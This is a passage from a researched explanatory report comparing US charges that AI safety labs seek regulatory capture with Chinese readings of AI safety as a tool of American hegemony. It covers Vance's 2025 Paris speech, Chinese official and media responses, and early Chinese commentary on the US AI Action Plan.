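# US officials' regulatory-capture charges against AI safety labs, and how Chinese commentators used them

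## What are the charge of regulatory capture and the reading of AI safety as hegemony?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Some companies that build the most capable systems also publicly argue for government rules against these dangers. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is the best-known of these "safety labs".

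Some American investors, rival developers and, since 2025, senior Trump administration officials say that AI companies stress danger to win rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. The White House adviser David Sacks made this charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic in October 2025. The hegemony reading, held by some Chinese commentators, is that Western talk of AI safety helps the United States keep its dominance and hold China back. Both treat safety as a cover for somebody's interest, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different origins and need different evidence.

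### How a rule can serve the firms it regulates

Regulatory capture means that a regulated industry or firm bends rules to benefit itself rather than the public. The idea owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Later writers tied it to his name.

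Stigler began from the state's power to coerce, which companies lack. A company with political influence can ask the state for money, but the subsidy will attract newcomers who share it, so the company does better to ask for control over who may enter the industry. Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will seek that control. An industry may also want the state to hold back substitutes for its product, and his main example was trucking. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railroads made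 longer hauls, on which trucks threatened them less. The laws were apparently meant to protect both the highways and the railroads.

With AI, the worry is mostly about the cost of compliance. Suppose a safety law requires every developer of advanced models, whatever its size, to spend $10 million a year on tests, audits and lawyers. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm with annual revenue of $10 billion, but 20% for a firm with $50 million. If both firms previously kept a tenth of their revenue as profit, the large firm's profit falls from $1 billion to $990 million, while the small firm's $5 million profit becomes a $5 million loss. The large firm may even end up making more money if it picks up the customers its rival loses. Much depends on how the law is drafted, though. If it exempts firms with revenue below $500 million, only the large firm has to pay.

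A law can also raise rivals' costs by requiring them to adopt one company's existing practices. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. A former congressional staffer told them that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to meet the same standard. An economist at a think tank replied, in effect, that such barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That is a fair point about companies trying to build the largest models, since $10 million in compliance costs would add only 1% to that amount, but it is weaker for smaller companies that adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

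### What would count as evidence of capture

An uneven burden does not prove capture, because useful rules produce uneven burdens too. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of drug approval, where established companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market.

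Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and commentators diagnose capture much too readily. They would have an accuser show three things:

- what the public interest is in the case at hand, stated so that evidence or argument could prove the account wrong
- that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's
- that the industry intended the move and acted on its intention, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

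Neither a firm's motive nor its gain can substitute for the last item. A firm can gain by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Carpenter and Moss illustrate the problem with an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney expected the commission to come round to the railroads' view. Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer predicted it.

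These standards are demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases. Suppose a safety lab supports compulsory testing and stands to gain because its rivals test less. The lab has a self-interest in the law, but it may also believe in the danger, and the law may be a good one. To establish capture, a critic would have to show, roughly, that the tests do little for safety or that a cheaper rule would do as much. The critic would also have to identify a change in policy, such as the removal of an exemption for small developers between the first draft of a bill and the final law. Finally, the critic would need letters, lobbying records or testimony showing that the lab pressed for the removal in order to burden those developers. While a bill remains a proposal, a critic can show only an attempt at capture.

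Some versions of the charge allow that many safety advocates are sincere. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, casts them as the "Baptists" in the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". The name refers to bans on Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because closed shops sent them customers. On this account, a company can profit from a campaign whose members are sincere. But the charge still requires a company that supports regulation for its own gain, and the evidence about that company's conduct has to meet the same standards.

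Even proof of capture would not settle what to do about the rule. Carpenter and Moss call capture "strong" when the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new system, and "weak" when industry influence has reduced the benefit but the public still gains on balance. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules weakened or removed. A government that drops a safety law to please companies that dislike it might therefore be as captured as one that passes a law to please Anthropic, which weakens the capture charge as a general argument for deregulation.

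The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues also feared corrosive capture most, with a majority worried about weak rules or none. Most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence it had. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One of the two reasoned that AI companies had yet to make a commercial success of their products, but the interviews took place in January and February 2024, so this part of the finding is dated. Wei and colleagues also observe that companies sometimes accuse others of capture when it suits them, a point that has dated less. They report that firms regularly told policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States could win an "AI arms race" with China.

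Other writers disagree about how likely capture is in this industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists conditions that favour it, including rapid innovation, concentrated resources and regulators who know less than the companies do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by contrast, argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors and have more often exploited existing rules. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news coverage of large AI events for methods of industry influence. They identified 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can document influence well but seldom contain the evidence of intent and effect that Carpenter and Moss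 ask for, and a list of patterns does not show that any particular safety rule was a bad one.

### The hegemony reading in its holders' words

Chinese writers had set out the hegemony reading well before 2025. In July 2023, the day after the UN Security Council's first session on AI, the state-run newspaper Global Times published the commentary *How will US weaponize AI for its technological hegemony?* (2023). It begins with a speech in which Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "set the rules of the game for AI". Global Times read this as a plan to turn rule-making into "a weapon against China". The commentary cites American restrictions on advanced chips and a reported plan to limit Chinese companies' use of American cloud computing, and infers that Washington will write AI rules in the same spirit. It adds that developing countries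 would also suffer because their technology would come under American control.

Schumer's words support the claim that American politicians saw a contest over who writes the rules. The commentary argues from chip controls to safety norms by analogy and gives no example of a safety rule that had harmed China. It does not mention Anthropic or any other lab.

Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) give a fuller version in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends and new developments in the global security governance of AI"), which Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published that March. Most of the paper concerns military AI. Zhu and Su argue that developed countries use "soft rules", meaning principles and good practices without legal force, to build their own advantage, and use their leading position in international bodies to form "small circles" that exclude China. In their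 account, the United States wrote its own values into the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 and the G20 then adopted too. It also brought AI into its security arrangements with NATO and with partners in Asia.

Zhu and Su's account of the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada proposed, fits the pattern less neatly. White House officials at first resisted the partnership, arguing that overcautious rules would hamper the technology. According to Zhu and Su, the United States joined to keep its leading role in writing the West's rules and because membership offered a chance to misrepresent China's uses of AI.

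Zhu and Su think the United States wants discourse power (话语权, *huayuquan*), the ability to set the terms of an international debate and so the rules that come out of it. They apply the term to American conduct at a summit on military AI in the Netherlands in February 2023. American officials there presented their country as a model of "responsible AI", and a Pentagon official told the press that China and Russia had not published comparable procedures. Zhu and Su grant that American rules came sooner because the United States had more technology and more experience of using it, but they object that the official left this out and blamed China for a lack of transparency. If "responsible" means having published procedures like the American ones, a country that develops the technology later is at fault from the outset. *A Reshaped World?*, an essay on ChatGPT and national security by scholars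 at Huaqiao University, also treats the power to set standards as something that comes with leadership in AI.

Chinese officials make a narrower complaint, which is about exclusion. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the Foreign Ministry asks countries to put equal emphasis on development and security, and opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in December 2024 that a small number of countries should not decide how the world governs AI, as Zhang (2024) reported in *UN envoy urges equitable AI tech access to bridge North-South divide*. Neither the ministry nor Fu calls safety a pretext in these statements, and the initiative borrows a good deal from British and American proposals on testing and risk management,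 as ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* notes.

### Safety and security in one word

Chinese statements on AI safety are also hard to translate, because the word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (freedom from accidents and loss of control) and security (protection from enemies). *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) shows how much the meaning can depend on context. For years Chinese leaders called for AI that was *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and seem to have been thinking of national security and sovereign control. When China's internet regulator required *anquan* evaluations of algorithms, it mainly wanted to stop politically sensitive or otherwise harmful content. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, and placed the call in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards.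 The word's meaning there was much closer to what an American safety lab means by "safety."

Chinese scholars often keep the meanings of *anquan* together on purpose. Liu Shiqiang and Xu Huiyuan (2025), in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("China's approach to global AI safety governance and its strategic practice"), place the whole subject under the Global Security Initiative, a Chinese foreign-policy programme. So when a Chinese author writes that Washington exploits AI *anquan*, the author may be criticising chip export controls, which Washington justifies by national security, or a lab's warnings about loss of control. Only the warnings are about AI safety in the sense meant in the capture charge.

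### Who acts, who gains and who is harmed

| | The capture charge | The hegemony reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A firm, through its own government | A state and its firms, often with allies |
| Who gains | That firm | The United States and its companies |
| Who is harmed | Domestic rivals and the public | China and, in many versions, developing countries |
| What would support it | Proof that the firm bent a rule against the public interest | Proof that safety rules or norms hold another country back, and that the US government means them to |

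The government has opposite roles in the two claims. In the capture charge, a company has misled the government or won it over, and officials can make the accusation while presenting themselves as the public's defenders. In the hegemony reading, the government is mainly to blame, and companies are its partners or instruments.

A policy can therefore fit the charge of regulatory capture but not the reading of AI safety as hegemony, or the other way round. A costly testing law that applied only inside the United States would burden American start-ups but not a Chinese company selling in China, and might even help that company. Export controls on chips hurt Chinese developers without raising costs for a small firm in California. A rule against releasing open-weight models could fit both claims, depending on who had asked for it and why. It is a separate question whether evidence for one claim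 supports the other.

### How to weigh Chinese sources

A Foreign Ministry statement is the best evidence of China's official position but poor evidence of what officials privately think, and its audience is often foreign. Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* reports that, after the 2023 initiative, a body under the ministry's direction held an event for foreign media at which an official criticised the "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain. The rank of the source also matters. Sheehan points out that an expert committee under the science ministry had called for human control of AI in 2021, but that this did not necessarily represent the leadership's view. The phrase carried more weight once Xi Jinping's initiative repeated it two years later.

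Commentaries in state media (outlets that the Chinese party or state runs) show which arguments the authorities permit or want to spread, but they do not show that anyone has made a decision. The People's Daily, the official newspaper of the party's Central Committee, is stronger evidence of the authorities' views than Global Times, whose English edition addresses foreigners. One article is also a poor sample of what state media argue. A few months after the Global Times commentary, the paper's Chinese-language sister site, Huanqiu, published *加强人工智能治理 世界必须携手面对* ("The world must join hands to strengthen AI governance"), which treats the risks of AI as a problem for all of humanity.

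The value of a scholar's article as evidence depends largely on who wrote it. Academics tend to sit on the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and Sheehan judges that they often have more influence on policy than their American peers. A prominent adviser's article may therefore indicate what officials are hearing. Zhang Dongdong (2024), a lecturer in a school of Marxism, contrasts a Western pursuit of "absolute security" with China's "universal security" in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路* ("Three global initiatives and a new approach to global AI governance"). The article follows official doctrine so closely that it is weak evidence of independent opinion.

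Scholars also disagree, sometimes within one institution. The Tsinghua centre that published Zhu and Su also published *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), a neutral preview of an American-hosted meeting of government AI safety institutes. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, warn against using the American-Soviet Cold War as a model for understanding AI and argue for global cooperation on its safety. Several leading Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have joined Western colleagues in signing warnings about extreme risks from AI. The hegemony reading is one Chinese view among others, and no count shows how common it is.

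Columns in the commercial technology press, such as Huxiu and TMTPost, are better evidence of what people in business and technology are reading and arguing about. These outlets are censored but do not speak for the state, and Chinese executives have less influence on public debate about AI policy than American ones. The difference between relaying an American accusation and endorsing it is especially important here. A translated report that Sacks has accused Anthropic of capture is evidence that the accusation reached Chinese readers, but only a columnist's own argument for it would show that anyone there believed it.

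## How did Chinese commentators respond to Vance's speech in Paris?

On 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance told political leaders to be suspicious when dominant companies ask for safety rules. His remark gave Chinese commentators an early opportunity to relay or endorse the capture charge. Over the next three weeks, responses to the speech came from China's Foreign Ministry, Global Times, China Daily (an English-language state newspaper) and Science and Technology Daily (which belongs to the science ministry). They discussed Vance's dislike of regulation, his pledge of American leadership and a warning that was clearly about China, but did not mention what he had said about companies.

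### What Vance said

The Paris summit was the third in a series that began in Britain in November 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. The French hosts called theirs the AI Action Summit. The Washington think tank CSIS wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that the new name marked a move from an exclusive focus on safety toward the adoption of AI.

"I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," Vance said near the start of his speech, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said he had come to talk about opportunity. Later he said that countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". At the end he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", a caveat that Hodges (2025) quotes in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

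Vance made the capture argument twice in the speech. In the second minute he said that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents". About nine minutes in, he said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation from the leaders in the room were very often those who already had "an incumbent advantage in the market". When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, governments ought to ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent.

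That is a reasonable question about any rule that an industry supports. But it falls well short of the standards that Carpenter and Moss set for a finding of capture, because Vance identified no rule, change in policy or company. He also gave no example to support his claim that incumbents are "very often" the ones demanding regulation. He did not name any safety lab, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised his comments on AI that October.

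Vance came closest to describing a mechanism when he turned to the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. He said that smaller firms must pay endless compliance costs or risk huge fines, and that some have blocked European users instead. But he did not suggest that any incumbent had asked for the GDPR, so his example describes an uneven burden rather than capture.

The remark about incumbents also came during a complaint about political bias. Just before it, Vance warned of "massive players" who would use AI to censor users or control their thoughts, and just after it he mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. Hodges, writing for the conservative Daily Signal, read the speech as addressing three audiences, Big Tech, the European Union and the Chinese Communist Party, and described Vance's vision as closer than Big Tech's to American values. A foreign listener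 could easily have heard the passage as part of an American quarrel over free speech.

Much of the rest of the speech was about American power. Vance promised that American AI would remain "the gold standard, worldwide" and that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips. He invited other countries to copy the light regulation his government planned to set out in an AI action plan, which was published in July. He also said that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

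Vance never named China, but he spoke of authoritarian regimes that had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda. He said these regimes also exported cheap, subsidised technology, "from CCTV to 5G equipment", and that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to close off ways adversaries might obtain dangerous capabilities.

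Vance dismissed safety but embraced security. The Chinese word *anquan* means both, so a Chinese official could fairly say that Washington had declined to discuss *anquan* with other countries while still citing it as its reason for restricting chips.

None of the four Chinese responses described below raises the obvious question of whether US chip controls serve the public or the incumbent, as Vance asked about safety rules. Vance wanted governments to be wary of market leaders who ask for rules, yet he pledged to keep the United States ahead, partly by restricting what its rivals could buy. Raising the question would have linked the charge of regulatory capture to the criticism of US hegemony.

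### Who signed the summit declaration

China was one of around 60 countries that signed the summit's declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its priorities include making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States and Britain declined to sign, as Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

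Britain's reasons differed from the American ones, as it cited national security and "global governance." Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech, but Chinese commentators treated the speech and the American refusal to sign as one event, and most of what they wrote covers both.

Signing the declaration committed China to little, since it sets out priorities and is not binding. But it put China on the same side as France, Germany and India, while the United States did not sign. Anyone defending China's position in the following days was also defending a text that called for safe AI, which would have made it awkward to endorse Vance's suspicion of safety rules.

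### What the Chinese delegation said before Vance spoke

The fullest Chinese remarks in Paris on AI safety came on Monday 10 February, the day before Vance's speech, so they cannot be a response to it. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, the most senior Chinese representative, spoke that day as Xi Jinping's special envoy. Xinhua's *Chinese Vice-Premier* (2025) reports that Zhang offered to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share the achievements of AI.

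Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and now an academic at Tsinghua University, spoke the same day at a side event held by the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation. She shared a panel on the science of AI safety with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Tsinghua CISS published her remarks in Chinese and English in *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* ("Fu Ying on AI safety and governance during the Paris AI Action Summit", 2025).

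Fu said that people in China mostly think about AI risk on two levels. The first is the risk from applications already in use in finance, medicine or city management. The government has tried to control this risk with laws and rules. The second is the risk from the technology's future development. On this level, she pointed out that China had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 British summit and had called for systems to test and grade AI risks. She added that Chinese scientists broadly agreed with their foreign colleagues about the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

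Fu then raised a third level of concern, geopolitical interference. She said American efforts to block China's technological progress had "poisoned" the atmosphere for cooperation just when cooperation mattered most. She recalled a 2019 meeting in Beijing at which Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had worried about the future of AI. She had replied that people could keep control of the machines if the United States and China worked together with other countries, but the machines were more likely to win if countries used AI against each other. Xinhua's *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025) led with this warning.

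Fu's argument differed from the hegemony reading that Zhu and Su had set out two years earlier. She treated the dangers as real and accused the United States of hindering efforts to deal with them by restricting technology. She did not call Western concern about safety a pretext.

### China's AI safety network and the exchange with Bengio

Fu also explained why China had no AI safety institute like those other governments had founded. She said China had instead set up an equivalent network, with government support. Many ministries, companies and research bodies in China work on AI safety, she said, and a network would let all of them take part, share information and join international discussions.

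The network goes by several English names. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, as does the English name AI Development and Safety Network, but the English version of Fu's remarks reverses the order. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call it the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. They consider its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of the most advanced AI, but expect it to face substantial domestic challenges and growing geopolitical tension.

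It is somewhat unclear how official the network is. Singer and colleagues' title credits the thinkers who built it, while MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* describes a semi-governmental organisation. On 11 February the network held an official side event in Paris, where it proposed a six-point initiative on international cooperation in AI safety and inclusive development. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua organised the event, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The event fell on the same day as Vance's speech, but it was part of the summit's programme and is not evidence of a reaction to the speech.

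The network is evidence against a simple version of the hegemony reading. Leading Chinese experts would have had little reason to build a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes if they had thought AI safety was only an instrument of American power. But they may also have wanted to gain discourse power by creating a body that can speak for China in international meetings. Fu herself gave participation in international dialogue as one of the network's purposes.

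Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* reports a "testy exchange" in which Fu and Bengio traded barbs on Fu's panel, whereas Tsinghua CISS recalls a lively discussion that was serious but had some humour. Fu and Bengio disagreed about open-source AI. Fu argued that openness, despite its risks, helps people find and fix safety flaws quickly, and that it fits China's belief that technology should benefit the people. Bengio feared that criminals and other bad actors would misuse open models, but he conceded that openness makes problems easier to spot.

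Fu added that the complete opacity of some large companies' models worried her more. The Chinese text is a little more pointed than the English because it refers to large companies "in some countries". Of the Chinese remarks from Paris, this one comes closest to the capture charge, because she described big, closed developers as a safety problem. But she was criticizing them for hiding how their models work, not for lobbying for rules to keep others out. She also spoke before Vance did.

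### What Chinese officials and media said afterwards

Some later publications only look like responses to Vance. For example, the article by Fu that the South China Morning Post ran on 12 February, under a headline about geopolitical interference, was an edited text of her side-event speech. The Tsinghua centre explained this when it reposted the article.

The Chinese scholars' meeting with French journalists, also on 12 February, may have been a response to the speech the day before. China Daily (2025) published the main points. Asked about relations with Europe, Fu said that the two sides had disagreements but should concentrate on what they could do together, and she spoke against "politicizing and securitizing" issues. Given the timing, her remarks may have been an appeal to the Europeans whom Vance had just lectured, but she had made much the same complaint about American policy before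 the speech, and the journalists had asked about China and Europe.

China's Foreign Ministry replied the same day. According to MLex's *China opposes ideological lines, national security overstretch in response to US VP* (2025), a journalist had asked about Vance's claims that authoritarian regimes used AI to control their citizens and subsidised cheap technology for export. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China took AI safety and security seriously, supported innovation by its companies and wanted AI technology to be open-source. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) reported that he also said China objected to ideological divisions, an inflated idea of national security and the use of trade and technology for political ends.

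Guo had said nearly all of this two days earlier, before Vance spoke, in answer to a question about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. CGTN's *China stands ready to enhance exchange and cooperation on AI* (2025) carries the same sentences about safety, innovation and national security, and Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines* (2025) has the passage on open source. The reply is therefore good evidence of the ministry's standing position, but it shows very little about what officials thought of the speech, especially since a journalist had chosen the subject.

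China Daily responded to the speech more directly in its editorial of 12 February, *AI needs global consensus on its governance* (2025). The editorial said it was no surprise that the new American administration disliked regulation, and regretted that the United States had stayed out of a consensus needed to control the destructive uses of AI. It described the chip restrictions under Presidents Biden and Trump as part of a strategic competition with China. Vance, it wrote, was "seemingly oblivious to the irony" of warning allies against authoritarian regimes while his own government was turning AI into a "decisive battlefield". The editorial also said that Vance put growth ahead of safety. It thus treats safety as something Washington neglects, and China's own AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 as part of the remedy.

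Two commentators responded to Vance's pledge of American leadership. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, told Global Times that hegemony was still the main barrier to the advancement of AI, and that a "hegemonic mentality" was disrupting cooperation. His printed remarks did not name the United States, but the context leaves little doubt that he meant it. *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (Gong, 2025), published in Science and Technology Daily on 1 March, quoted Vance's "gold standard" line as proof that the United States meant to strengthen its dominance. Gong contrasted this with China's wish to see AI benefit humanity and its efforts at the United Nations to help developing countries.

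Chinese media also noticed the rift with Europe, but made less of it than one might expect. A China Daily news report contrasted Vance with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who had called for global regulation. Gong was less flattering to the Europeans, presenting them as one more competitor for leadership. Gong quoted Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as saying that global leadership was "still up for grabs", and cited a newspaper report that Macron wanted to stop overregulation from leaving Europe behind.

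Other coverage used the American absence from the declaration to promote China's proposals. Cao (2025) reported in the China Daily article *China pursues AI to benefit all* that the absence made Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant. In *薛澜:我们掌握 AI 发展方向,全球治理至关重要* ("Xue Lan: we control the direction of AI's development, and global governance is crucial"), ap Dafydd noted for the state broadcaster CGTN that the United States had vowed to stay at the forefront of AI and had stayed out of the declaration.

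The four responses that address the speech at any length, or answer a question about it, divide as follows.

| Response | Dislike of regulation or safety | American leadership | Europe's position | Warning about authoritarian regimes | Remark about incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry, 12 February | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shen Yi in Global Times, 12 February | No | Yes | No | No | No |
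| China Daily editorial, 12 February | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gong, 1 March | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All four are in English and from official sources, so they were probably written for foreign readers. Seven web searches in Chinese, which named the news sites Guancha and The Paper, Xinhua, Tencent Research Institute, and Tsinghua and Fudan universities, found no Chinese-language article about the speech. Such articles may well exist, since the searches returned mostly English pages. It is unknown what Chinese business people or scholars said to each other about Vance's remark.

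### Why the remark about incumbents drew no comment

For one thing, the main passage on regulatory capture takes up only three of the speech's 95 sentences, and it names nobody, so an editor had no company to write about. Still, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, noticed it and discussed it under the heading "Safety and regulatory capture". In *Emergency blog post*, he admitted to reading between the lines a little, but thought Vance might want any safety regulation to be very light.

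Chinese writers may also have relied on news agencies. China Daily's news report quotes Vance as saying that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative sector", as does *Vance puts Europe China on notice over AI regulation* in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Roll Call's transcript has "industry" instead of "sector". The shared wording suggests a common source, perhaps an agency report or an advance text. Vance first mentioned incumbents less than a minute before that line, and a writer working from a few quotations could have missed both that mention and the later passage.

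China's diplomatic position probably mattered as well. Its representatives had come to Paris with a new safety network and had signed a declaration in favour of safe AI. If state media had agreed with Vance that safety rules tend to serve incumbents, they would have weakened the case for the global governance that China was promoting. Fu and the Foreign Ministry were both recommending open-source AI, and an American vice president's distrust of "massive" incumbents would have been useful support for an argument against closed American models, but nobody cited it for that purpose.

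The responses instead raised the charge of hegemony in a new context. In 2023 Global Times had objected to rules that Washington might write, whereas its report on Paris set Shen's complaint about hegemony beside America's refusal to sign a common text. The two complaints are compatible if the United States wants only rules it writes itself, but a theory that explains both writing rules and refusing them is hard to test. Vance's speech also fits poorly with the version of the theory that concerns AI safety, because he openly asked for American dominance and treated talk of safety as a hindrance to it.

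## How did Chinese analysts read the US AI Action Plan?

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), which Vance had promised in Paris. The plan recommends fewer rules at home, more exports of American AI and tighter controls on the chips that China can buy. The capture charge appears in it only once, in a quotation from Vance, and the Chinese analysts discussed below did not pick it up. Those who wrote of American hegemony saw it mainly in chips, exports and alliances, and the scholars among them thought Washington was putting competition ahead of safety. Like the capture charge, three of the four analyses raise a concern about industry influence, but they describe technology companies or investors shaping policy from inside the government in ways that remove rules.

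### What the plan recommends

Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. They described a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and expected whoever had the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards. The rest is mostly a list of tasks for federal agencies, and the plan does not by itself require AI companies to do anything. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

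The White House asked agencies to revise or repeal whatever "unnecessarily" hinders AI, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years. It also asked agencies that fund AI projects to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. But the same section says that Washington should not interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent laws", and doesn't specify which laws count as prudent.

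Other recommendations concern the rest of the world:

- **Exports.** The Commerce Department should gather proposals from American companies for complete packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to sell to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance".
- **Chips.** Officials should explore ways to verify the location of advanced chips, and should control the component sub-systems of chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves. Allies that sell what America withholds could face secondary tariffs.
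- **International bodies.** American diplomats should "counter authoritarian influence" in organisations such as the United Nations and the International Telecommunication Union. The White House complained of burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition.
- **Chinese models.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, should check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party "talking points". It should also look for backdoors and other security flaws in adversaries' systems.

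The plan also keeps a good deal of safety research. The White House concedes that how the most advanced models work inside is "poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain a particular output. It proposes a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and resistance to hostile inputs. It justifies this largely on military grounds, arguing that an unpredictable system is hard to use where lives are at stake. CAISI would also work with developers to test their models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

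The plan's firmest safety measure, on biology, would require institutions that receive federal research money to use suppliers of synthetic genetic material that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary promises. The rule would indirectly bind the suppliers too, but no comparable rule would apply to the companies that build AI models.

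### One borrowed sentence about incumbents

The officials make the capture charge in the introduction by quoting Vance's claim that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". They do not name a company or a rule that an incumbent had sought. Their main example of harmful regulation is Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which they say "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", but they do not allege that AI companies had asked for it.

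In its section on open-weight models, the AI Action Plan does not accuse closed companies of exaggerating danger to keep open competitors out, although a critic of the safety labs might have made that charge there. It argues that start-ups can use open-weight models without depending on a closed provider, and that businesses often have data too sensitive to send to one. It leaves the choice between open and closed release to each developer and says that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

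Chinese analysts therefore had very little to relay. Their silence about capture tells us less than the silence after Paris.

### Dominance through chips and exports

Global Times responded almost at once with *美发布"AI行动计划"应对中国竞争* ("US issues 'AI Action Plan' to meet Chinese competition"), in which Ni and Wu (2025) wrote that the plan, a strategy for American industry, was full of geopolitical intent to confront, restrict and suppress China. They cited its passage on Chinese influence in international bodies and its tighter chip controls. They also reported the Foreign Ministry's reply of 24 July, in which Guo Jiakun said that countries should share the benefits of AI and not play up confrontation.

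The fullest criticism in the article came from Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's academy. Zhou noted that Trump favoured deregulation and wanted to expand AI exports, whereas Biden had sorted foreign buyers into tiers, but said both had taken the same line on exports to China. Washington, Zhou argued, had stretched the idea of national security and abused export controls, hurting companies in both countries. Zhou also called AI safety and governance a common challenge for humanity and said the two governments should cooperate on it. Zhou thus criticised security as an excuse for trade restrictions but accepted safety as a real problem, a distinction that can be easy to miss in Chinese because *anquan* means both.

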